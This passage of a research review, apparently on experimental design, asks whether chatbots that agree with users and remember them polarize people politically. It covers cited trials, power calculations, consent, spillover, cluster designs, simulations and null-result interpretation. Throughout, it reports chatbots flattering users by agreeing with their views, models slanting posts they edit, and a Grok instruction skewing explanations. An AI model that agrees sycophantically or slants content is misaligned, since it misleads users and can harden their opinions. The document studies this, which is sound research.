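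A chatbot that agrees with its users also faces fewer obstacles. It can respond to any opinion a user expresses, so it doesn't have to steer the conversation towards a chosen issue. People may also like it better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. Agreement might therefore bring a commercial reward instead of the penalty that Velez and colleagues describe. Political conversations are rare, though, which would still limit the effect.

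### Longer studies of agreement and memory

Several other experiments have followed people through repeated conversations with chatbots. Each has part of the design needed to test whether a chatbot that agrees with its users polarizes them.

| Study | Length | People | What differed | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | 3,160 | Hidden argument against the user's view | Users' choice |
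| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | Agreeing, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Personal advice |
| Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | 4 weeks | 2,028 | Warmth and memory | UK policy or personal wellbeing |
| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you* | 5 days | 992 | Memory, a personal profile or neither | Relationship advice |

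Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to the right comparison. Participants had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas, many of them involving a questionable decision such as ending a friendship. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they were no more certain of their views, no less intellectually humble and no more inclined to think themselves better than average. This is some evidence against the idea that weeks of agreement make people steadily more certain of their opinions. However, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, and agreement may affect people's views of a quarrel with a friend differently from their views of a political party.

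Kirk and colleagues ran the trial most relevant to politics. They made a chatbot warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity, and randomly gave half of the participants a version that remembered earlier conversations. Half of the participants discussed UK policies, choosing from 25 topics, and the chatbot argued for each policy. In separate tests, the warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic.

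The main results concern attachment and wellbeing, but participants also rated their support for a policy before and after each conversation about it. Researchers could use those ratings to see whether a warmer chatbot, or one with memory, left initial supporters and opponents further apart. Because the chatbot always argued for the policy, it might have moved both groups in the same direction.

The trial also shows why single conversations are a poor guide to a month of use. At first, people found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. In contrast, a single conversation with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on people's belief that AI is conscious, but a month of conversations strengthened it. Political effects could also fade or grow with repetition.

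Memory had little effect on most outcomes in that trial, and Akbulut and colleagues also found mostly null results for personalization. Over the five days of their study, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, whether or not it had information about them. But the study was designed to detect effects of 0.30 SD, about ten times the size of the Facebook estimate from 2020. Five days is also a short time for a chatbot to learn about someone. People told the chatbot with memory more about themselves as the study went on, so its answers might have become more personal in a longer study.

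In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people in the memory group were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice even on the first day, when it had nothing to remember yet. The chatbot's extra instructions on how to personalize its answers probably caused the difference. To isolate the effect of memory, a test should give both groups' chatbots the same instructions and vary only the stored information.

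The political effects of memory are still worth testing despite these null results. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a user's stored beliefs, such as a political stance, influence an answer that shouldn't depend on them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary conversations from 38 students and found that giving models this history often made them more sycophantic. The study measured the models' answers but not the students' opinions.

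### The missing experiment

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a study that has not been run, would follow 600 to 900 people for six months and compare an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to present several perspectives, and no assigned chatbot. It would measure the right outcomes, namely affective polarization and positions on eight to ten policy areas. But with 200 to 300 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 to 0.17 SD or larger, even if people's answers at the beginning and end correlate at 0.8. It also doesn't include a chatbot that deliberately agrees with users, so it couldn't show whether agreement caused any change.

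A better experiment would randomly assign people to an agreeing, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and separately turn memory on or off:

| | Memory on | Memory off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing | Supports the user's opinions and remembers them | Supports opinions expressed in the current conversation |
| Neutral | Takes no side and remembers the user | Takes no side and starts afresh each time |
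| Challenging | Questions the user's opinions and remembers them | Questions opinions expressed in the current conversation |

The chatbot would apply its style to any opinion a user expresses but would never introduce politics itself. All versions should be equally polite, accurate and detailed. Otherwise, people might react to rudeness or unhelpfulness instead of disagreement. The neutral version needs particular care, because an unmodified model may already lean towards agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore used a second step to remove validating phrases from each neutral reply.

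The study would mainly test whether the agreeing chatbot leaves Democrats and Republicans further apart than the neutral one after sixteen weeks. The surveys would cover the same feelings and policy views as the political deactivation study, and also how certain people are of their views. Monthly surveys would be better than weekly ones, because frequent questions about politics could reveal the study's purpose. The researchers should recruit similar numbers from each party.

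#### Finding enough political conversations

Letting participants choose their topics makes the experiment realistic, but many would hardly ever mention politics. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues had about 64 conversations each in eight weeks. Of these conversations, 0.3% were about immigration, 0.04% about abortion, and roughly 0.7% about the midterms. At those rates, a person would discuss the election about once in sixteen weeks, and the agreeing and challenging chatbots would encounter few political views to agree with or challenge.

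Researchers could instead recruit people whose chat histories show that they already discuss politics with a chatbot. Someone who does so in 10% of their conversations would have about 13 political conversations in sixteen weeks. The results would apply only to such people, but these are the people a politically sycophantic chatbot is most likely to affect. Suggesting political topics on the home page would also increase exposure but make use less natural.

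#### How many people and for how long

The basic income experiment gives a rough idea of the sample needed. With 2,566 respondents in two groups, it had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. For the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the agreeing and neutral versions, an experiment with three equal groups would need about 3,850 respondents. If 81% of people answer the final survey, the researchers would have to randomize about 4,800 people. To detect a difference of 0.03 SD, they would have to randomize over 13,000.

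Testing the effect of memory requires no extra participants, because everyone with memory on can be compared with everyone with it off. Testing whether memory makes agreement more polarizing is much harder, because it requires comparing the effect of agreement in two halves of the sample. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between those two effects takes four times as many people, about 19,000. A study of 4,800 could detect only a difference of about 0.10 SD.

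The researchers should survey people again three to six months after the experiment and commit to doing so whatever the first results show. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the effect of the hidden instruction was so small, so they never learned how much of the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation lasted. In the debates studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the chatbots' effect had disappeared when people answered again months later.

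### Three ways to run it

| Method | Realism | Control | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' own platform | Moderate, because people must switch to a new product | High | High |
| Browser extension | High on computers, but usually misses phones | Limited | Moderate |
| Company's own product | Highest | High for the company, low for outsiders | Low per person |

A purpose-built platform gives researchers control over the chatbot's instructions and memory, and a complete record of conversations. But participants can keep using their old chatbot for anything important or private, which dilutes the treatment. The platform may also behave differently from the product it imitates. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask the chatbots test questions from their own accounts. They argue that personalization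 makes standard tests a poor guide to how chatbots behave in practice.

A sixteen-week experiment with 4,800 people would cost about $500,000, before paying for programmers and the models. At the rate Velez and colleagues paid, the conversations would cost $64 per person, and four surveys at $10 each would bring that to $104. Velez and colleagues sent about 1,600 invitations for every person they randomized, so recruiting 4,800 people would take about 7.5 million invitations.

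*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to change what people saw on X. A similar extension could rewrite a chatbot's replies before they appear, so participants could keep using their usual chatbot. But chatbots usually display replies word by word, so the extension would have to hold back each reply until it was complete, and do so in every group to keep the groups comparable. The chatbot's own record would still contain the original reply. With memory on, the chatbot would build on words the user never saw, and the user might find the original when they opened the conversation on their phone.

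Researchers could avoid that mismatch by adding an instruction to each message before it reaches the chatbot, because the chatbot would then write the altered reply itself. However, the instruction could show up in users' chat history and reveal the experiment to them.

Installing an extension is also a lot of work for participants. For a seven-day study of ChatGPT's environmental impact, *GPTFootprint* (2025) had people download and unzip a file, install it in Chrome and use ChatGPT only in that browser. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) used an extension to study everyday chatbot use for two weeks, but had only eight participants. Piccardi and colleagues recruited over a thousand people, so larger studies are possible. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, says its extension had been tested only on computers and suggests asking people about use on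 other devices.

The best place to run the experiment would be a chatbot company's own product. The company can change the chatbot's instructions for a random group of users on every device they use, without asking anyone to switch or install anything. It would still need to survey users about politics, because chat logs don't show how people feel about parties.

Outsiders could approximate this by paying people to change their chatbot's own settings, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's feed. A random third would add a written preference for a chatbot that supports their views, a third for one that takes no side, and a third for one that questions them. Half of each group would also turn memory off. Account settings usually carry over to phones, so this would be cheap and realistic. But participants would know which version they had, so those who asked for agreement might discount it.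 The chatbot also might not follow the preference consistently.

Researchers could sensibly start with a pilot that uses the settings method to find out how often people discuss politics and how much the versions differ. They would then build a platform only if the differences were large enough to justify it.

### Consent and debriefing

Warning people that a chatbot may try to influence them could change the result. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) randomly showed some people a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views, and found that the warning helped protect them from persuasion. Velez and colleagues told all participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Every group received the same notice, so it didn't bias the comparison, but it may have made the effect smaller than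 it would be without a warning.

Researchers have an ethical duty to tell participants that they are altering the chatbot, but they don't have to reveal which version each person gets. A consent form could explain that chatbots in the study differ in tone, memory and how they respond to opinions, and that some of these differences may influence political views. Researchers could test how much such notices matter by giving some participants, chosen at random, a more detailed warning.

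The agreeing version raises a harder problem, because researchers would deliberately give people something they suspect is harmful. Nyhan and colleagues declined to increase like-minded content on Facebook for this reason. Researchers could make the agreeing chatbot no more sycophantic than products people already use. An independent committee could also check the results each month and stop the experiment if hostility between parties rises sharply.

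Participants need a way to stop while the experiment is running. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and Velez and colleagues had a system that alerted them to unsafe exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues told everyone afterwards which version they had used and let them ask for their data to be deleted. Letting people remove data needn't ruin a dataset. In the study of 38 students, participants could remove any exchange they wanted to keep private, and only six did, removing 14 in total. Researchers using an extension should make sure that it uninstalls or switches itself off at the end.

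Debriefing can undo at least some effects. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief. The effect of months of agreement from a chatbot may be harder to reverse, because someone who has grown more confident in a defensible opinion has no specific error to correct. The debriefing could instead show people examples of their chatbot agreeing with them, along with good arguments for the other side.

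Debriefing all participants when the experiment ends would interfere with the follow-up survey, which is supposed to measure what lasts without any correction. If the first results show no serious harm, the researchers could debrief a random half of participants at the end of the experiment and the rest after the follow-up. Comparing the two halves would also show whether the debriefing works. If the agreeing chatbot has clearly made people more hostile, the researchers should debrief everyone immediately, even though they could then no longer measure how long the effect lasts without correction.

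## Effects that spread from person to person

Even a flawless sixteen-week experiment with a chatbot that agrees with its users would measure only the effect on those users. They also argue with relatives, post online and vote, so some of the effect could spread to people who have never used a chatbot. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that, for reasons like this, experiments on individuals can't settle whether social media polarizes societies. Their argument also applies to chatbots, but less strongly, because most chatbot conversations are private.

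### Why individual effects may not add up

Polarization is a relation between groups, so it depends on how people affect one another as well as on what each of them thinks. Suppose, by analogy, that researchers give electric heaters to a few hundred randomly chosen households on a cold night. Those homes end up warmer than the rest, and the power stays on everywhere. If most households in the country switch on a heater, however, the grid may fail and cut power to everyone, including households without one. Researchers could study individual homes for years without predicting the blackout, because it depends on total demand.

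An effect can also grow as it passes between people. In a Facebook experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite, some US users saw a message that let them announce they had voted and showed how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 among their friends. The total was 5.7 times the direct effect.

Feedback makes the long-run result even harder to predict. YouTube's recommendations adapt to what viewers watch, and viewers' tastes adapt to the recommendations, so a measurement at one moment can't show where the process started or where it will end. Politicians also learn from their audiences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found incivility among US politicians had risen by 23%, partly because uncivil posts earned approval. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds for three months would not alter what politicians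 write.

Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. In the 2020 experiments, people with a chronological Facebook feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and reshared. They were therefore still partly exposed to the algorithm's selections, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that a null result for individuals is weak evidence about effects on society, and that experiments like these will usually underestimate social media's effects. Their other main objection, withdrawal asymmetry, also suggests underestimation. The conclusion about null results follows from their premises, but the claim about underestimation is less certain because feedback can also dampen an effect. For example, if a chatbot wins voters for one party, the other party may campaign harder.

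### How interference hides an effect

Write Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) for person i's thermometer gap. Here zᵢ is 1 if that person uses a chatbot and 0 if not, and z₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's choices. The no-interference assumption is:

Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ) for every person i and any two lists z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ

The assumption is that a person's outcome can depend on their own chatbot use but not on other people's. Without it, "the effect of using a chatbot" has no single value, because the effect can vary with how many other people use one.

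Suppose the assumption fails in a town where each resident's thermometer gap follows this invented rule:

gap = 40 + 1 × (own use) + 2 × (share of other residents who use a chatbot)

In a hypothetical town where the gap is 40 points without chatbots, researchers give chatbots to a random half of the residents. A person's own use adds 1 point, and other residents' use adds 1 point for everyone. Users end up at 40 + 1 + 1 = 42 and non-users at 40 + 0 + 1 = 41, so the experiment finds an effect of 1 point. If everyone used a chatbot, other residents' use would add 2 points instead of 1, and the gap would be 43, which is 3 points higher than without chatbots. If a person's own use had no effect, both groups in the experiment would be at 41, and the researchers would find no effect even though the town had become more polarized.

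In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) distinguishes local interventions, which change only one person's social media use, from global interventions, which change everyone's. In Felton's example, the local effect is 1 point and the global effect is 3 points. Felton compares a local intervention to one tenant quitting smoking in a badly ventilated apartment building full of smokers, where that tenant still breathes the neighbours' smoke.

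Recruiting strangers from all over the country stops participants from influencing each other, which makes the comparison between them fair, but people outside the study still influence them. Felton points out that the no-interference assumption can hold within a sample and fail in the population. If everyone in the example already uses a chatbot, a deactivation experiment on scattered individuals moves each of them from 43 to 42. That correctly estimates the effect of one person quitting alone, but it would be a poor guide to a national ban, which would bring the gap down to 40.

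The local effect can even have the opposite sign from the town-wide effect. Suppose the last number in the rule were −2, perhaps because users explained the other side's views to their friends. Using a chatbot would still raise a person's own gap by 1 point, but a town where everyone used one would end up at 39, less polarized than before.

### What individual experiments can still settle

Supporters of individual experiments can reply that such experiments can test the first step of an effect that spreads. If the theory is that agreeable chatbots harden their users' opinions and that these users then antagonize their friends, an experiment can test whether the users' opinions harden. If they don't, the effect can't spread in that way.

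Experiments on individuals also limit how large an effect on society is plausible. Eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 SD in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. If that effect spread as much as the effect on voting did in the Facebook experiment, it would total about 0.19 SD (0.034 × 5.7), or 0.39 SD at the upper end of the confidence interval. Anyone who claims that such a campaign would move a country by 1 SD has to explain how the effect could multiply almost thirtyfold.

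Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept part of this. They write that experiments on individuals can help a person decide whether to take a break from social media, since the people around them will keep using it, as in the experiments. They also think such experiments are necessary for testing specific design changes. They were less concerned about interference in the X experiment that moved hostile posts up and down, because the researchers changed the posts themselves, so other users' feeds could undo less of the change.

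The reply fails when chatbots polarize people without first changing users' opinions. If chatbots put a local newspaper out of business, residents may become more polarized whether or not they use a chatbot, and an experiment on users would find no initial effect of chatbot use on their opinions. An experiment on individuals can therefore rule out a particular route to polarization, or put an upper limit on how much it contributes, but it can't rule out every route.

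### How chatbots differ from feeds

Users of a social network see each other's posts, but a conversation with a chatbot normally stays between the user and the company. People in a chatbot experiment are therefore unlikely to influence each other inside the product. However, if a company trains its next model on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, today's conversations will influence the answers other people get next year. This influence spreads much more slowly than a reshared post.

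Outside the product, the most obvious way for effects to spread is ordinary conversation. A medical trial, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), tested a similar route by giving some patients access to a chatbot. Patients who used it might change how their doctors worked, which could affect the doctors' other patients. Among patients without the chatbot, the researchers compared those whose doctors had seen chatbot users with those whose doctors had not, and found no spillover. This is mildly reassuring, but doctors can rely on years of training, and a friend who hears a chatbot's argument about immigration may have no such training.

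People also publish what chatbots write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instructed nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Even people who avoid AI encounter this shift when they read such posts.

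Some chatbots are built into a feed, where interference is as strong as on any social network. X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature with 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of the claims in Grok's explanations supported the post. When a post opposed them, more than half did. Most of the imbalance came from one line in X's instructions to Grok, an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. A user who presses the button sees the slanted explanation and may repeat it in a public reply.

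Politicians and journalists may also adapt to chatbots. Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, argues that social media's largest effect by far is the feedback that audiences give to content producers, and that experiments on users don't measure it. This feedback should be weaker with chatbots, because a private conversation has no public count of likes. But campaigns could still tailor their web pages to chatbots, and news sites that lose visitors to chatbots could cut staff or seek a more partisan audience.

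A model update can also reach hundreds of millions of people at once. If the update introduces a slant, it pushes everyone the same way, whereas the effects of a thousand newspaper columnists who lean in different directions largely cancel out in national opinion. The slant affects society as a whole, but it isn't interference, because nobody's treatment changes anyone else's outcome. An experiment that compares two settings of the model can't detect the slant, because both groups get the update.

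### Randomizing groups instead of individuals

Researchers can measure effects that spread by randomly assigning whole groups of people to a treatment. This design, called a cluster-randomized trial, works best when people mostly influence others in their own group. Felton suggests that such trials could be especially valuable for studying widespread access to generative AI.

Households are the smallest practical clusters. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) describes an experiment by Princeton University and a local polling firm in 30 Indonesian provincial capitals. The researchers randomly assigned 1,502 social media users to three groups: one was asked to quit social media for a month, another was asked to quit along with everyone in their household, and the third carried on as usual. Mental health improved in both groups asked to quit. According to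 Felton, the trial suggests that each person benefits more when people quit together. But only about 33% of the other household members complied, so the experiment mostly compared quitting alone with quitting alongside a few relatives.

A political version could give everyone in a household the same chatbot, either one that agrees with its users or a neutral one. Households are easy to recruit, but relatives often share the same politics, so researchers would learn little about arguments between opponents. Schools and workplaces are more politically mixed. An employer that provides a chatbot for its staff could randomly choose which offices get which version, and researchers could survey all staff about politics, including those who rarely use the chatbot.

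Social media companies can divide their users into clusters, with many friendships inside each cluster and few between them, and assign everyone in a cluster to the same condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies already test new features this way, yet the academic studies run with Meta assigned individuals. A chatbot company has no list of its users' friends, so researchers would have to ask participants whom they talk to about politics and invite those people as well.

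Even towns aren't isolated from each other. People commute, watch national television and choose among the same presidential candidates. An experiment that randomizes towns can measure the effects of conversations between neighbours, but it would miss the effects of how national politicians and media respond, because those would reach treated and untreated towns equally. To measure those effects, researchers would have to randomize countries.

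#### Varying the share of people treated

A trial that treats everyone in some towns and nobody in others measures the total effect but can't separate the effect of a person's own use from the effect of other people's use. A randomized saturation design can separate the two. Researchers first assign each cluster, such as a town, a share of people to treat, then choose those people at random. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) credits this two-stage procedure to Hudgens and Halloran, who described it in 2008.

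The invented rule from the earlier example would produce these thermometer gaps:

| Share of town given a chatbot | Users | Non-users | Difference | Town average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 40.0 | – | 40.0 |
| 25% | 41.5 | 40.5 | 1.0 | 40.75 |
| 75% | 42.5 | 41.5 | 1.0 | 42.25 |

Users and non-users differ by 1 point in every town that has both, and an ordinary experiment would measure only this difference. The spillover appears in the column for non-users, whose gap rises from 40.0 to 41.5 as more of their neighbours use chatbots.

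In *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, Liu and Shaikh (2026) develop tests for this comparison of untreated people at different saturation levels. One checks whether spillover is zero for every person, and another checks whether it stays below a limit chosen in advance. The second is more useful here because some spillover is almost certain, and researchers mainly need to know whether it is large enough to change the conclusion.

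*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) compares this design with assigning individuals and with assigning whole clusters, and analyses how much precision researchers may lose by using it if there turns out to be no spillover.

### What clusters cost

People in the same town resemble each other, so each additional resident adds less information than a stranger from elsewhere would. The design effect measures the loss:

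design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people surveyed per cluster, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between clusters. With 500 people per town and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 11,000 residents of 22 towns provide about as much information as 1,000 people assigned individually.

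A political deactivation experiment needs about 11,000 individually assigned people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. If researchers instead assigned whole towns, the same number of people in 22 towns would let them detect only effects of about 0.10 SD or larger. To detect an effect of 0.03 SD, they would need about 121,000 people in more than 240 towns. At $65 per person, that would cost almost $8 million instead of about $700,000.

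Surveying more people in the same 22 towns adds little, because however many residents answer, they can't provide more information than 1,100 independent people would (22 ÷ 0.02). Adding towns helps much more. If researchers survey 50 people in each of 220 towns, the design effect falls to 1.98, and the same total of 11,000 people provides as much information as about 5,600 independent people. But researchers would still have to change chatbots for most residents of the treated towns, including those they never survey, and only a chatbot company could do that cheaply.

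Smaller clusters lose much less precision, even if their members are more alike. The values of ρ for households and workplaces below are illustrative.

| Cluster | People surveyed in each | ρ | Design effect | People needed to match 1,000 individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | 2 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1,400 |
| Workplace | 50 | 0.03 | 2.47 | 2,470 |
| Town | 500 | 0.02 | 10.98 | 10,980 |

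Researchers can reduce the loss by also surveying people before the experiment, because earlier answers account for many of the lasting differences between towns. They can't do much about local events. With only 11 towns in each group, a corruption scandal in one town could noticeably affect the result.

Whether the 500-person town design is worthwhile depends on how far effects spread. With the same number of people, the smallest effect it can detect is about 3.3 times (the square root of 10.98) as large as when individuals are randomized. It is therefore more likely to find an effect only if changing a whole town has more than 3.3 times the effect of changing one person. Effects on voting that spread through Facebook would have exceeded that threshold. Nobody knows whether effects on political opinions formed with a chatbot would, so a saturation experiment in workplaces would be a sensible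 first step.

### Simulations as a bridge

No experiment can randomize countries, but researchers can simulate them. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread, people repeatedly update their views by combining their original opinion with what their friends appear to think:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion friends express

The number λ measures stubbornness. At 1, people never change their minds, and at 0 they simply copy their friends.

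Suppose the two sides start at −1 and +1, a gap of 2.0, and people listen only to their own side. Everyone uses a chatbot to polish their posts, and it makes the opinion in each post 10% more extreme. If λ, the weight people give their starting opinion, is 0.3, someone who starts at +1 moves to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.07 after one round. Their friends have moved too, so the next round takes them to 1.12. Their opinion settles at about 1.30, and the gap grows from 2.0 to 2.6. If the chatbot instead makes the opinion in each post 10% milder, the gap shrinks to 1.6.

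A small edit can therefore have a large effect, but the size depends heavily on λ, which is an assumption about people. With λ at 0.6 and the chatbot unchanged, the edit that makes posts more extreme widens the gap only to 2.14.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a version of this model with a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They found that if 60% of users let a language model edit their posts, average opinion on abortion could shift by up to 8.9 times the slant the model would add in one round of editing. They took the size of the edits from their tests of language models, which makes the simulation more realistic than one with an invented slant. But they assumed people's stubbornness and starting opinions, and the slant was multiplied most when people were least stubborn. Their result also concerns average opinion rather than the gap between the two sides.

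The choice of rule matters as much as the numbers. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) notes that simple models can produce consensus, separate clusters or fragmentation, depending on how much disagreement people tolerate. A simulation that can produce any outcome isn't evidence for one of them until researchers fit it to data. According to *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), work in this field draws on national polls, short laboratory experiments and records from social media platforms. A model of chatbots and polarization would need more specific data:

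| What the model needs | Where researchers could get it |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot's effect on its user, and how fast it fades | Experiments on individuals, with follow-up surveys |
| How strongly people influence each other | Saturation experiments |
| Who discusses politics with whom | Surveys that ask people to name their conversation partners |
| How many people on each side use chatbots for politics | Chat logs and surveys |
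| A test of its predictions | Later polls that played no part in building the model |

Research on misinformation has come closest to this. Experiments had found that community notes, which are fact-checks written by users, had a fairly large effect on the people who saw them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 US election. It predicted that the notes would barely reduce the misinformation people saw, because influential accounts spread false posts before a note appeared and many posts never got one. Observational studies later confirmed that the notes came too late to make much difference. The experiments on individuals had suggested too large an effect on society, so such experiments don't always understate it.

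Researchers have also begun to replace the equations with language models that play citizens and talk to each other. This lets a simulation include what people say, which numerical models usually ignore, as *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) points out. But *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes sycophancy as a common problem among simulated citizens, and *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* cites a study in which they converged because they accepted arguments more readily than they rejected them. A simulation could therefore show chatbots bringing people together merely because its citizens agree too easily. Researchers could check for this by putting the simulated citizens through an experiment that real people have already completed, such as the one with chatbots posing as Democrats and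 Republicans, and comparing the changes in the two groups' thermometer ratings.

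## How to read a result of no effect

Many of the largest experiments on social media found no statistically significant effect on polarization, and many chatbot experiments will probably find none either. Such a null result is easy to misread, because it can have at least four explanations.

| Explanation | Example | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The study was too small | Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed a change of 0.027 SD in feelings about parties | The minimum detectable effect |
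| The effect is too small to matter | Nyhan and colleagues found a change close to zero in affective polarization, with a very precise estimate | An equivalence test |
| The treatment hardly reached people | In the study by Velez and colleagues, 40% of people with the persuasive chatbot never encountered its topic | Logs of what people saw |
| The study measured a different quantity | People cite five weeks without Facebook as evidence about ten years with it | The estimand |

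### What the study could have detected

The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated a study with new participants. It determines the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all repeated studies would miss that threshold by chance. The true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of them to reach it.

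In the eight-week chatbot experiment, the standard error was 0.018 SD, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.05 SD. The estimate of 0.034 SD was smaller than that, but it still counted as significant because Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the direction the chatbot argued. If 0.034 SD is the true effect, an identical study with an ordinary two-sided test would produce a significant result only about half the time, so two teams could run the same experiment and report opposite conclusions.

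With two equal groups and no measurement before the experiment, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detection is:

people needed = (5.6 ÷ effect in SD)²

If answers to a baseline survey explain 70% of the variation in later ones, the study needs only 30% as many people.

| True effect | People needed without a baseline | With a baseline that explains 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 SD | 3,100 | 940 |
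| 0.05 SD | 12,500 | 3,800 |
| 0.034 SD | 27,000 | 8,100 |
| 0.02 SD | 78,000 | 23,500 |

The figure of 70% is realistic for feelings about parties. Nyhan and colleagues had 23,377 participants and a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD for affective polarization, which implies that earlier answers and background characteristics explained roughly 70% of the variance.

Small studies can also mislead when they find an effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.03 SD and the standard error is 0.05. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.098 SD from zero, so any significant estimate will be more than three times the size of the true effect.

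Two non-significant results can together be evidence for an effect, so counting how many studies found a significant effect is a poor way to combine them. Allcott and colleagues estimated that in 2020, leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030 SD. Neither result was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But if the two samples are independent, averaging the estimates weighted by their precision gives a reduction of about 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.053. This calculation is only suggestive, because nobody planned it in advance and it mixes two apps.

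### Ruling out an effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. To show that any effect is small, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose a threshold, such as 0.05 SD, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05 SD. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of that range, each with a 5% error rate.

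For the eight-week chatbot experiment, the interval is:

0.034 ± 1.645 × 0.018 = 0.004 to 0.064

The interval excludes an effect of 0.10 SD but not one of 0.05 SD. It also excludes zero, so there probably is a small effect.

Ruling out an effect can take more people than detecting one. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 10% more people for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.05 SD than it would need for the same chance of detecting a true effect of that size. If the true effect is 0.02 SD, ruling out 0.05 SD takes about twice as many people as when the true effect is zero, because the estimate will tend to be closer to 0.05 SD.

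Nyhan and colleagues used equivalence tests to rule out effects of 0.12 SD or larger on their eight main outcomes. They could rule out effects of 0.10 SD or larger on all but one, which was how consistently people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology. They describe these tests as exploratory. Researchers should choose the threshold before seeing the data, because afterwards they can always pick one just outside the confidence interval.

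#### Bayes factors

Arceneaux and colleagues used Bayes factors to assess the null results of their French deactivation experiment. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

For polarization, the Bayes factors ranged from 0.06 to 0.14, so the data were about 7 to 17 times as probable if leaving Facebook had no effect as if it had one. Someone who had thought an effect 50% likely should now consider it 6–12% likely, and someone who had thought it 80% likely should now consider it 19–36% likely.

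A result of no effect can be overwhelming evidence against a large effect and almost no evidence against a small one. Suppose a study with a standard error of 0.05 SD estimates an effect of exactly zero. That estimate is about 3,000 times as probable if there is no effect as it would be if the effect were 0.20 SD, but only 1.2 times as probable as it would be if the effect were 0.03 SD. A Bayes factor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which effect sizes the researchers assumed.

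The French figures are also for people assigned to leave Facebook. Only about 36% of them said they had stopped checking their feed, and a Bayes factor can't correct for that.

### Did the treatment reach people?

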